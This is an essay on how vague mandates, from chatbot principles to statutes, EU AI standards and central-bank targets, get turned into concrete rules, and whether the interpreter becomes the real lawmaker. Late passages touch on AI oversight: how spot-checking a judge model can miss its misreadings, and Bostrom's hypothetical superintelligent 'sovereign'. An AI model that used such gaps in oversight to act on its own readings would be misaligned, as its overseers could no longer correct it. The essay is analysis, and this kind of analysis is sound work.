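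The argument is convincing as a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Some principles take almost no judgment to apply. Buyl and colleagues give the example of maximizing an answer's length, which anyone can check by counting characters. A text can also settle some cases and leave others open, and a judge who contradicts it in a settled case has made a mistake. Razeghi accepts this when he describes annotators who go against a consensus of principles as misreading or ignoring the text.

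Disagreement between models could therefore mean that the text is vague or that some of the models are wrong. Zhang and colleagues say they checked their judges' disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the principles, not from oversight or error. The homeschool case supports this, but another of their cases is less convincing. A user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the chatbot gave a simplified educational example. o3 failed the answer for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. Many people would call that verdict a mistake, because explaining how banks assess risk doesn't advise anyone to do anything with their money.

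The results for the equality rule are also hard to attribute to vagueness alone. The five judges disagreed on it more than on any other rule. But when one Qwen model applied it under different reading instructions, its verdicts hardly changed, and they were more stable than for any of the other 55 rules. If the wording had many possible meanings, the different instructions should have changed that model's verdicts too. The judges may have differed over something the instructions didn't cover, such as what to do when a rule has no bearing on the conversation, or some of them may have applied the rule badly.

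Rewriting the rules provides some evidence that the original rules were vague, since a judge that only made random mistakes would probably have kept making them after a small change in wording. The evidence is limited because He and colleagues used one model as the judge, and at least one of the new rules was easier to satisfy.

A better test would include cases where nobody seriously disputes the correct verdict. Disagreement on those cases would measure error, and any additional disagreement on the others would roughly measure how vague the principles are. A panel of people should judge the same cases, because if careful readers disagree as often as the models do, the text is the more likely cause. Repeating the test with newer models would also help, because more capable models should make fewer mistakes but still couldn't resolve questions the drafters left open.

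Razeghi points out that a dataset of fixed pairs can't show how often a chatbot asks what the user means, answers tentatively or refuses, because the chatbot didn't write those answers. In a long conversation, the chatbot's early replies also affect what the user asks next. So a model could choose the right answer from every stored pair and still resolve conflicts differently when it writes its own answers.

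Vagueness and error have different remedies. If o3 misapplied the passage on financial advice, OpenAI can use a better judge or correct o3's verdicts. But if the Model Spec's writers hadn't decided whether a science curriculum may leave out evolution at a parent's request, even a better judge couldn't find the answer there. Training the chatbot on that judge's verdicts, or on o3's, would still teach it an answer.

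## Which institutions do the translating

The source of a translator's authority largely determines who can correct it and how long that takes. If the Model Spec leaves open whether a science curriculum may omit evolution, OpenAI's staff can decide because the company owns the model. An agency that defines need for a housing program must have authority under a statute, and the firm that writes the agency's software must have it under a contract.

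### Agencies and the intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* courts don't let Congress pass that power on. Congress may let an agency fill in a law's details only if the statute contains an *intelligible principle* to guide the agency. Justice Elena Kagan summarized the test in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), writing that the statute has to make clear what general policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends, and that an agency whose decisions affect the whole economy needs more guidance than one that defines a technical term. The Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935, and it has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest".

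Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued in *Regulating by Robot* that giving this power to machines rather than officials poses no special problem. A machine-learning system can't run without an objective function, so somebody has to state its goal in measurable terms. If "the public interest" is clear enough for the courts, a goal precise enough to compute must be too.

Coglianese and Lehr also considered an objection based on private power. The Supreme Court has been hostile to laws that let companies regulate their competitors, and a machine is even further from government than a company is. They reply that an algorithm has no interests of its own and that officials can reject its output or switch it off. They also compare it to a measuring instrument, since officials who use a thermometer to decide how cold to keep fish haven't delegated anything to the thermometer. In a case they cite, the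 Federal Communications Commission used a private company's audience figures to apply its limits on radio station ownership. An appeals court allowed this because the Commission still decided what served the public interest.

The comparison works better for fish than for housing. Everyone agrees on what temperature is, so an official who relies on a thermometer doesn't hand over a policy choice. But rent burden and homelessness are competing definitions of housing need, and an official who accepts a vendor's need score also accepts the vendor's choice of definition.

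It also matters who supplies the precision. Coglianese and Lehr expect that if Congress expressly authorized an agency to use machine learning, it would also state the objective. More often, they think, Congress would give an agency head an ordinary task, and she would decide to use an algorithm for it. The objective function would then come from the agency or its contractor, but courts applying the nondelegation doctrine look at the guidance Congress gave. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can cure an unlawful delegation by adopting a limit of its own. So if Congress told an office to hand out flats however it liked, the office couldn't save the statute by adopting a precise formula.

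Their conclusion probably holds, because courts accept vague statutes, but the objective function does little to support it. Coglianese and Lehr make the conclusion conditional on authorized government officials specifying the objective. In a footnote, they suggest that courts might examine a system more closely if only junior staff had chosen its objective and made its other value judgments. Such staff can have a lot to decide. For example, an agency can usually set how many wrongful refusals it will accept to avoid one wrongful payment, and Coglianese and Lehr warn that the cost of holding hearings could influence that number.

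### What a number is worth

*Consumers' Research* tested whether Congress has to supply numbers itself. Federal law requires phone carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. The statute contains no rate or cap, only a requirement that the money be "sufficient". The FCC wrote the formula:

contribution factor = fund's projected expenses for the quarter / carriers' projected revenue for the quarter

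The factor was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022, so a carrier that expected $100 million of relevant revenue owed $25.2 million. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, asked the FCC to set the factor at zero and then went to court, arguing that Congress had to set a rate or a ceiling.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, because the law would include a numerical limit, even though a limit that high would have no practical effect. The majority read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, just as a request for sufficient food for five people rules out ordering 500 pizzas. The ceiling works only because the statute also limits what the money is for. A subsidized service must be essential to education, health or safety, affordable, and already used by a substantial majority of residential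 customers. Within those limits, the FCC may still choose between a larger subsidy and more recipients.

Under this reasoning, an exact limit can fail to constrain an agency at all, while a qualitative goal can constrain it a great deal if the law explains the goal's purpose. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a dissent that two other justices joined, thought that only the legislature could set what he regarded as a tax rate, SCOTUSblog reported. In his view, the FCC should not have written this formula.

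Congress could go further and put an objective function into a statute. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, imagine laws that contain a learning algorithm, such as a pollution limit that adjusts as factories and their customers change their behaviour. Legislators would have to specify a *cost function*, an objective function expressed as a penalty for the system to minimize. This would give the public explicit trade-offs to debate, as in Mökander and Schroeder's imagined tax system, and leave the agency less room to pursue its own goals.

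Cuéllar and Huq see two drawbacks. Legislators can't write such a system themselves, so they would depend on programmers whose preferences may differ from theirs. And because the law could keep adapting without a new vote, a majority could go on governing long after voters had removed it. A vague statute at least lets later officials change how it is applied.

### Courts and unclear statutes

Until 2024, agencies also benefited from the *Chevron* decision of 1984, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Coglianese and Lehr relied partly on that deference, which the U.S. Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and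 has kept it since. The majority assumed that every statute has a single best meaning, however impenetrable the text. *The End of the Chevron Era* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) identifies this premise as necessary to the ruling.

Suppose the town's rule on rent burden were a federal statute. The seasonal worker got the extra points under one way of calculating her burden but not under the other. Under *Chevron*, the agency could probably have defended either method. Now a court, rather than the agency, would choose the method, and she might win. Congress still would not have made the choice.

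*Loper Bright* preserves the discretion that Congress grants to agencies. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term by regulation, and others tell it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under these statutes, courts decide how far the agency's authority extends and check that it reasoned properly within those limits. They also still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy decisions. So Congress can let an agency define a word by adding "as the Secretary defines it", or omit that phrase and let judges settle the meaning.

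The agency should probably set the weights. A judge can find that "need" includes homelessness, but she can't work out from the word's meaning whether need should count for 0.6 or 0.7. She can, however, ask why the agency chose 0.6 and reject the rule if the agency has no reason. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that such procedures let courts oversee agencies that know far more than judges do. He would also require AI systems that make governance decisions to give their reasons. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, though, and Caputo hopes research into the inner workings of models will help people check.

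It is not yet clear exactly where courts will draw the line between a statute's meaning and an agency's discretion. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) list how to police delegated discretion among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open. Their paper, *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, comes from a foundation that campaigns for smaller government. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that the end of *Chevron* explains why the Court left the weak intelligible-principle test alone a year later. It also points to the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have explicit permission from Congress for decisions of great importance. Both give judges other ways to limit what agencies do.

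### Contractors

All of this law concerns agencies, which often don't write the software they use. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that over half of federal agencies' AI tools came from commercial vendors, according to *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024). Experts believe the share is higher in state and local government, where fewer employees could build such systems.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) opens with a case from Wisconsin, where judges used a commercial program called COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence, partly because the program used gender, which Wisconsin law forbids judges to treat as a sentencing factor. The state explained that men and women took the same assessment, but that the program compared each person with a "norming" group of the same gender.

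That comparison could matter a great deal. Suppose a raw score of 20 is higher than the scores of 90 percent of women but only 60 percent of men. A program that ranks people within their own gender would make a woman with that score look far more dangerous than a man with the same one. If it ranked everyone together, they would look the same. Somebody has to choose between these methods, and either might be defensible, since men and women reoffend at different rates.

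When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question. But it advised the Court not to take the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin officials had ever discussed the issue, and concluded that the state had left it to the vendor.

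Wisconsin was not unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed public records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies produced no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. Some may have had such records and failed to find them, but without them an agency would still struggle to check the objective a vendor had built into the software.

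Purchasing law explains part of this. Mulligan and Bamberger describe rules designed to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders. In general, only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Contracting is also largely exempt from the public notice and comment that normally precede a change of policy. An agency can therefore adopt a new definition of risk by buying a product that contains one. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises the further problem that some local government purchases avoid even ordinary bidding.

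The same legal form can give an agency very different amounts of control, as the FCC's phone fund and COMPAS show. A private non-profit company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue estimates. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Consumers' Research* that this is lawful because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The FCC can also change the contribution factor for 14 days after publishing it. Wisconsin had final authority over COMPAS too, since it could have stopped using the program, so a court that asks only who has final authority would approve of both arrangements. But officials can't revise a choice that they don't know the vendor has made, whereas they can revise a projection that they can read.

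### From caseworkers to system designers

Designers had begun to gain power well before governments bought machine learning. In 2002 the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change in an article on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. They started with *street-level* bureaucracy, in which officials meet citizens and use judgment in each case. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officials still have some contact with citizens but enter each person's details into a program that guides the decision. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build or manage the system or answer questions from the public.

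Bovens and Zouridis argued that in the last stage, discretion passes to the legal staff and IT specialists who convert legislation into software. Decisions become more consistent, but a misreading of the law affects everyone whose case the software handles, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Appeals also fit the older arrangement better, because a student can contest her own refusal, but the decision that produced it may be a line of code written three years earlier that nobody announced.

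Cuéllar and Huq expect learning systems to move these judgments even further from the people they affect. Their example is a program that would match refugees with places to live. Its designers would decide what counts as a good match before they knew who would arrive, and most would understand little about refugees' lives. A resettlement officer might know just as little when she first met a family, but she could ask them questions.

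### Europe's standards committees

The European Union leaves much of this translation to technical committees. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. Suppliers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and reduce the remaining risks to an "acceptable" level. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' ministers defined these levels numerically. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had already asked two private associations of national standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details.

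The standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method must show that its method satisfies the Act.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee. National standards organizations send experts and cast the formal votes. Many of those experts work for technology companies or consultancies, which can pay for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that experts from such firms made up more than half of the committee. European consumer groups and trade unions may take part and comment but can't vote.

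There is a good argument for filling these committees with engineers, who know what a test can measure and which requirements no product could meet. But that knowledge doesn't help them decide how many qualified applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject before the risk becomes unacceptable. A committee can avoid the question by requiring each company to set and document its own limit. The choice has then passed from the legislature to the Commission, then to the committee, and finally to the company the law was supposed to regulate.

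The Commission's original deadline for the standards was April 2025, but the first major draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The committee's delay therefore affected when the law would apply, even though the committee had no power to suspend it.

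Elected politicians keep some control. The European Parliament or a member state can object formally to a standard, and the Commission can then refuse to publish the standard's reference or withdraw it. If the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". People can also read more of the rules than before, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that such standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

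### An order on neutral chatbots

AI companies don't need a mandate to decide how their chatbots behave. They can ask the public for principles, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, but they decide what to do with the answers. A government that buys a chatbot can make demands of its own. President Trump did this in July 2025 with an executive order on "ideological neutrality" in the language models that federal agencies buy. The goal then passed through several hands:

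1. The order requires models to be truthful and to act as neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, and it tells officials to leave suppliers some latitude in how they comply.
2. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to collect basic documents from suppliers, including their rules on acceptable use and a description of the model. Users also need a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests.
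3. The supplier promises in the contract to comply. If it breaks that promise and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge it for the cost of removing the model.
4. The supplier decides how to test for neutrality.

Nobody in the first three steps defined a measure of neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in late 2025. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased with different political slants, and had a model check the answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own and covering only one side of an issue. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same kind of request from opposing political positions, and had a model judge whether the chatbot handled both equally well.

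The tests can give different results. A chatbot that tells everyone, in equally harsh terms, that both parties' immigration plans are terrible could do well in a comparison of pairs because it treats the two sides alike. It would do badly on OpenAI's test because it volunteers its own opinions. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, while Anthropic rated OpenAI's GPT-5 even-handed on 89 percent of Anthropic's pairs of requests. A supplier could truthfully put either kind of figure in a bid, but the two aren't comparable, since most real conversations have nothing to do with politics and all of Anthropic's requests did.

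Truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict. If one side's position depends on a false claim about vaccines, a truthful chatbot has to treat the two sides differently. The order calls for both qualities but does not specify how to weigh them against each other, so the supplier decides that too when it trains the model.

This arrangement lets the president act quickly. He can amend the order with a signature, and his budget office could require all suppliers to take the same test. Congress didn't vote on the goal and would need to pass a law to change it. The order governs only what federal agencies buy, but it could affect other customers too, because a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model rather than train a separate one for the government.

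### Two central banks

Central banks have done this kind of translation for decades, using public numbers. Since 1977 US law has directed the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The statute doesn't define stable prices. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve's policy committee announced that annual inflation of 2 percent, measured by a price index based on consumer spending, was most consistent with its mandate. The better-known consumer price index usually rises a little faster, so the choice of index slightly changes what 2 percent means. The committee declined to set a similar number for employment, saying that maximum employment depends largely on things monetary policy can't control.

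The committee has since revised its approach without any change in the statute. In 2020 it decided to let inflation run moderately above 2 percent after periods below that level, so that inflation would average 2 percent over time. It dropped that strategy in 2025. Congress questions the chair at regular hearings and could write a different target into law, but it has not voted on any of these decisions.

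In Britain, the finance minister, an elected politician called the Chancellor, sets the inflation target. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to state at least once a year what price stability means, and the Chancellor does this in a letter to the Bank. A committee at the Bank then sets interest rates to meet the target. The Chancellor set the target at 2.5 percent in 1997 and replaced it in December 2003 with 2 percent on a different price index. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter.

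The statutes also treat the other goals differently. British law has the Bank of England support growth and employment only "subject to" price stability, which is a strict ranking. American law lists employment and prices side by side, so the Federal Reserve has to decide how much unemployment it will accept to bring inflation down. The Federal Reserve therefore decides both how to define its goals and how to weigh them, while the Bank of England does not fully control either decision.

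The argument for the American arrangement is that a government choosing its own inflation target could raise it to get cheap credit before an election, and people who expected this would demand higher wages in advance. Britain addresses this risk by letting the government choose the target but making it do so publicly, so voters know which minister to blame if the target is a mistake. American voters would have to blame either a committee they didn't elect or Congress, which never picked a number.

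The speeds in the table are rough, because bills and lawsuits vary enormously.

| Translator | Source of authority | Who can overrule it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | A statute | Courts, on what the statute means; Congress, by a new law | Often years: the phone-fund case ran from late 2021 to mid-2025 |
| Software contractor | A contract with an agency | The agency, if it knows about the choice | Days for a setting it can see; otherwise perhaps not before the contract ends |
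| CEN and CENELEC | A request from the European Commission, with legal effect under the AI Act | The Commission, sometimes after an objection from the Parliament or a member state | Months or longer |
| AI company, in products for the public | Ownership of the model | The company's own management; legislatures, by law | Days or weeks for the company, usually years for a law |
| AI company, in sales to US agencies | A contract under the president's order | The agency, under the contract; the president, by changing the order | Weeks or months under the contract; the president can change the order in a day |
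| Federal Reserve, on its inflation target | The 1977 statute | Congress, by a new law | As long as a bill takes; Congress has not done so |
| Bank of England, on interest rates | The 1998 Act and the Chancellor's letter | The Chancellor, by changing the target; the Treasury can also give orders on interest rates in extreme circumstances, with Parliament's approval | A new letter can change the target at once |

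## Whether the interpreter becomes the sovereign

A Chancellor who dislikes how the Bank of England pursues price stability can send it a new target. Other translators are harder to correct, and an old argument holds that an interpreter whom nobody can correct has become the *sovereign*, the holder of final lawmaking power. Applied to machines, it runs as follows:

1. A mandate in words decides no cases until someone interprets it.
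2. The people it governs therefore live under the interpretation, not under the words alone.
3. If one interpreter's reading is binding and nobody may correct it, that interpreter decides what the mandate requires.
4. Whoever decides what a law requires, free from correction, is its real author.
5. The agency, laboratory or model that translates a mandate has this power.
6. The translator is therefore the sovereign, and the voters are not.

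The first four steps are general claims about interpretation. The fifth is a factual claim that may be true of some translators and not others.

### Hoadly, Hobbes and Gray

In a sermon before King George I in 1717, Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, made the general claim that "whoever hath an absolute authority to interpret any written, or spoken laws" is "truly the lawgiver, to all intents and purposes", and that the person who first wrote or spoke them is not. He was attacking clergy who claimed the right to tell other Christians what Christ's laws meant. He argued that a church whose clergy had such authority would be their kingdom, not Christ's. The quotations follow the text Sparks reprinted in 1823 in *Collection of Essays and Tracts in Theology*.

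Hoadly argues in the sermon that if Christ neither guided nor corrected the decisions of such clergy, they would be kings "whether they happen to agree with him, or to differ from him". His complaint would therefore also apply to a translator who read every mandate correctly but answered to nobody.

Thomas Hobbes described a similar danger in *Leviathan* (1651). In Part 2, *Of Common-Wealth*, he argues that a law consists in its meaning rather than its letter, and that every law needs interpretation. People easily misread short laws because a word or two can have several senses, and long laws are more obscure because they contain more ambiguous words. A crafty interpreter can give a law a sense its maker never intended, "by which means the Interpreter becomes the Legislator". His remedy is to let only the sovereign appoint interpreters. In Part 3, *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, he applies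 the same idea to Scripture, arguing that whoever has lawful power to make a text law can also approve or reject interpretations of it.

Hobbes argues that a subordinate judge's mistake binds the parties to the case but doesn't change the law. However, if the sovereign knows of a wrong judgment and allows it, it becomes a new law for cases exactly like it, provided the law is of a kind the sovereign can change. By that standard, a legislature has adopted a housing program's method of calculating rent burden if it learns of the method and leaves it in place, but not if it was never told.

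John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, applied Hoadly's sentence to judges. In *A Realist Conception of Law*, an extract from a 1909 book, he defines law as the rules that courts lay down to decide people's rights and duties. He argues that if an interpreter with absolute authority is a lawgiver, then someone with absolute authority to say what the law is must even more clearly be one. He imagines a man whose reservoir bursts and floods a neighbour's land, in a state where no statute, precedent or custom covers the case. A court in Utah might make him pay, while a court in Nevada might not. Gray thinks it is a fiction that either court discovered existing law.

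He contrasts judges with scientists and doctors. If Newton had miscalculated the earth's orbit, the earth would have kept to its path, and a man with German measles still has German measles even if every doctor in town diagnoses yellow fever. A court's mistake, however, becomes law. A housing office resembles both the doctors and the court. Like the doctors, it can be wrong about whether a man has a home. But if the voters didn't set the scale, its decision to give sleeping in a car eight points out of ten can't be wrong in that way, and it still determines who gets a flat.

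Gray rejects the view that a legislature commands whatever it could have forbidden but didn't. He gives the example of a man who hires an architect to build him a house, and the architect builds the stairs the way he always does. The man could have had them built differently, but he never thought about it, so it is a strain to call the stairs the owner's creation. Boston's negotiators were in much the same position with the order in which the school software filled seats.

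### A scorer who can be wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Hoadly and Gray in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he begins his reply with a game in which the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense, the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, because no player can overturn a ruling, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

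Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. No ruling in that game could be wrong, and the players could not work out the score, only predict what the scorer would announce. Giving a scorer the final say in cricket does not turn it into scorer's discretion, so having the last word does not make someone the author of the rules. Hart adds that players can tolerate some bad rulings and still be playing cricket, but if bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, they are playing scorer's discretion.

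*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on legal argument, explains how a ruling can be valid and false at once. A judge who finds someone guilty ends the dispute, and the institution then treats that person as guilty. The judge also asserts that the facts and the law support the verdict, and has to defend that assertion with reasons that others can attack. A program that returns only a ranked list of tenants ends the dispute over the flats without giving anyone reasons to examine.

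Hart's reply depends on everyone at the cricket ground being able to see whether the batsman ran. He holds that a rule binding judges exists only if judges generally follow it and a large majority would criticize a breach as wrong. Suppose the match is played in thick fog, and only the scorer has a camera that can see through it. If he invents a run, the record is still false. But the players can't object to any particular ruling, and their own statements about the score are now guesses about what he will announce. They couldn't tell a scorer who applied the rule from one who made up plausible totals. So Hart's reply shows that an interpreter can be wrong even when nobody else can tell, but it doesn't show that the players still control the game.

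The reply also works best where a rule has what Hart calls a core of settled meaning. The town voted to rank need above time waited, so a programmer who gives need a weight of 0.4 has done the equivalent of recording a false score. But much of translation involves choices the ballot doesn't settle, such as whether the weight should be 0.6 or 0.7, and Hart accepts that the scorer has to choose in such cases.

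### Weak and strong discretion

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that people who say judges have discretion often confuse several ideas. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his work give three examples. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has discretion in a weak sense. He needs judgment, but he has a standard and can fail to meet it. An umpire who rules on whether a runner reached second base before the ball also has weak discretion, because nobody can overturn the ruling. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong discretion, since his orders give him no standard for choosing.

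An interpreter becomes an author only when they have strong discretion, meaning that no standard set by someone else governs the decision. Someone whose task calls for judgment, or whose decision is final, may still be carrying out another person's instruction. An office that has to decide which of two families is more overcrowded is in the same position as a sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers.

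But an order can seem to contain a standard and still leave strong discretion. Suppose one soldier has spent ten years in a supply office and another has seen two years of combat. If the officer never considered which of these counts as experience, a sergeant who prefers one is completing the order as well as following it. The same happens when an office decides whether crowding or homelessness is the greater need. The word "need" makes the decision look like an application of the voters' standard, but that standard does not settle the question.

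Dworkin denied that judges have strong discretion even in hard cases. He argued that when rules run out, judges are still bound by legal principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* records that Hart continued to disagree. In a postscript published in 1994, he described the law as "indeterminate or incomplete" in places and held that judges fill the gaps with a limited power to create law.

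Translators mostly don't need to settle that dispute. Dworkin's judges can draw principles from a long record of decisions, and they write opinions to show how they used them. Principles could also rule out some housing formulas, such as one that might leave a family waiting forever. But nobody could plausibly derive a weight of 0.65 rather than 0.7 from a principle. The programmer therefore has strong discretion among the formulas that principles allow, whichever philosopher was right about courts. Critics can still call her choice stupid or malicious, as Dworkin allowed, but they can't accuse her of disobeying the voters by making it.

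### Making ends specific in public

The philosopher Henry Richardson accepts in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that officials unavoidably complete the goals they receive. People learn what an end involves by pursuing it, so they can't settle it fully before looking for means. They make it more specific as they go, by deciding who should do what, for whom and under which conditions. After hearing about the man who sleeps in his car, a town that voted for "greatest need" might decide that need means first of all having nowhere to sleep indoors, and it would still be pursuing the goal it voted for.

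On this view, Christiano's division between citizens who choose aims and experts who choose means can't hold, because agencies settle aims whenever they write rules. Richardson fears domination, in which officials impose duties on citizens at their own discretion. His remedy is to make goals specific through a fair public process that treats citizens as free and equal. Legislatures debate, agencies propose rules and respond to comments, and affected groups may negotiate a draft. The agency's interpretation of a goal can then be part of the public's reasoning about what it wants.

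But a process can be open to everyone and still involve very few people. Most citizens never comment on a proposed rule, and an agency that has to answer comments doesn't have to follow them. The committee that wrote the donor-lung score asked the public for weights and then replaced some of them with its own. Richardson could reply that the committee at least gave reasons, which people could dispute. That makes the process better than a private decision, but it doesn't settle how much influence the public needs for the result to count as the public's own.

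Machines also make goals specific far more often than agencies do. An agency that issues a dozen rules a year can take each one to the public, but a chatbot may give a more specific meaning to "avoid harm" in every conversation where the principle affects its answer. The public can debate the principle and look at a sample of the answers, but nearly all of this interpretation happens outside any public process. People can also only debate an interpretation if they can find out what it is.

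### What "absolute" requires

Gray quoted Hoadly's sentence but not the paragraph after it, in which Hoadly exempts ordinary government. Hoadly grants that in civil society someone other than the legislators may have to interpret the laws. He says this authority is "not absolute" because the legislators see what happens in the world, can take back the task of interpretation, and will step in when necessary. They therefore remain the legislators. Christ, in his view, issued his law once and never intervened to correct its interpreters, so a church with final authority would have nobody above it.

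William Law, one of Hoadly's opponents, also focused on the word "absolute". In *William Law's Defence of Church Principles*, a collection of letters he wrote between 1717 and 1719, he replied that Hoadly's argument would count equally against the authority of parents, masters and princes. Their authority is real even though it isn't absolute, so a church's could be too.

Gray could have challenged the exemption for civil government. As Hart points out, if a legislature passes a statute to correct a court, the same court will interpret that statute. The court could in theory misread every correction, but the legislature can use plainer words each time, and a court that kept misreading them could no longer claim to have misunderstood.

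Voters fit Hoadly's picture of a civil lawmaker less well than a parliament does. Parliaments meet regularly and can question officials, but the people who voted on the 100 flats can't examine the formula together, and the office can't ask them as a body what they meant. Until the next vote, they are nearly as absent as Hoadly's Christ and depend on councillors, courts and journalists to watch the office for them.

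Hoadly's reasons suggest four tests for telling a servant from a sovereign:

- Can the people who gave the mandate, or someone acting for them, see how the interpreter reads it?
- Can they overturn a reading without the interpreter's consent?
- Can they give the job to someone else?
- What does each of these cost them in money, time and risk?

Cost makes sovereignty a matter of degree. Suppose a town suspects that a vendor's formula departs from the mandate and that this costs its residents an amount L. An inspection costs k and has a chance p of exposing the problem, and fixing the formula would then cost c. The inspection is worthwhile only if:

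p × (L − c) > k, which means L > c + k/p

If an inspection costs 20,000, a repair costs 100,000, and inspections expose the problem half the time, an inspection is worthwhile for the town when the departure costs it more than 140,000. That threshold rises to 500,000 if inspections succeed one time in twenty, and to 2.1 million if they succeed one time in a hundred. The town has the same legal right to correct the vendor in all three cases, but in the last the vendor can cause losses fifteen times as large as in the first before an inspection is worthwhile. Once the threshold exceeds anything the residents could lose, the vendor's authority is in practice absolute.

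The tests also rely on people forming their opinion of the interpreter independently of it. In Mökander and Schroeder's imaginary tax system, the software gradually shapes taxpayers' attitudes. Citizens could keep every legal power to overturn its policies but slowly lose the wish to do so.

### An agency, a laboratory and a model

A U.S. federal agency usually passes the tests in theory, because it must publish its rules, courts and Congress can correct it, and the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies. It has the most freedom in choices that a statute leaves open, such as weights.

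Software can undermine this arrangement without changing the law. Wisconsin could have overturned the interpretation built into the sentencing program COMPAS, or replaced the vendor. But while it didn't know how the program treated gender, it could hardly have had a good reason to do either, so the vendor was close to being the sovereign on that one question.

Whether a laboratory becomes the sovereign depends on whose mandate it is interpreting. A government agency that contracts with a laboratory can reject the product and buy another. The members of the public who gave Anthropic and OpenAI their views could read the published data, but they couldn't reverse an edit or give the work to a different company, so in relation to them, each laboratory was sovereign over the final text.

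The interpreter's power was limited, however. Hoadly objected to interpreters whom Christians would be "indispensably and absolutely obliged" to obey, and nobody is obliged to obey a chatbot. A user who dislikes one company's idea of harm can ignore the answer or try another company, and a legislature can regulate them all. This defence weakens when an employer, school or benefits office chooses the chatbot, because the people who have to use it can't leave as easily. It also fails if every company interprets the principle the same way.

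A model that judges answers during training has the least authority of its own, because the laboratory can read its verdicts, discard them and replace the model. The laboratory is the sovereign in Hobbes's scheme because it appoints the interpreter. Models apply the same rules differently, so a laboratory that chooses the judge also chooses what the rules mean, and it can't blame the model for the result.

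The number of verdicts makes that control weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model gives a million verdicts and the staff read a random thousand. If the model misreads a principle in one verdict out of every 5,000, it gives 200 bad verdicts, and the staff have only an 18 percent chance of seeing any of them. They would then have to recognize the misreading. So a laboratory can have complete legal and technical power over its judge and still train a chatbot on readings that no person chose or noticed.

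### An interpreter of what humanity would want

The extreme case, still hypothetical, is a system that has the job of interpreting the wishes of humanity as a whole and is far more capable than any person or institution. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two forms that a superintelligent system could take. A *genie* carries out one command, then waits for the next. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range goals.

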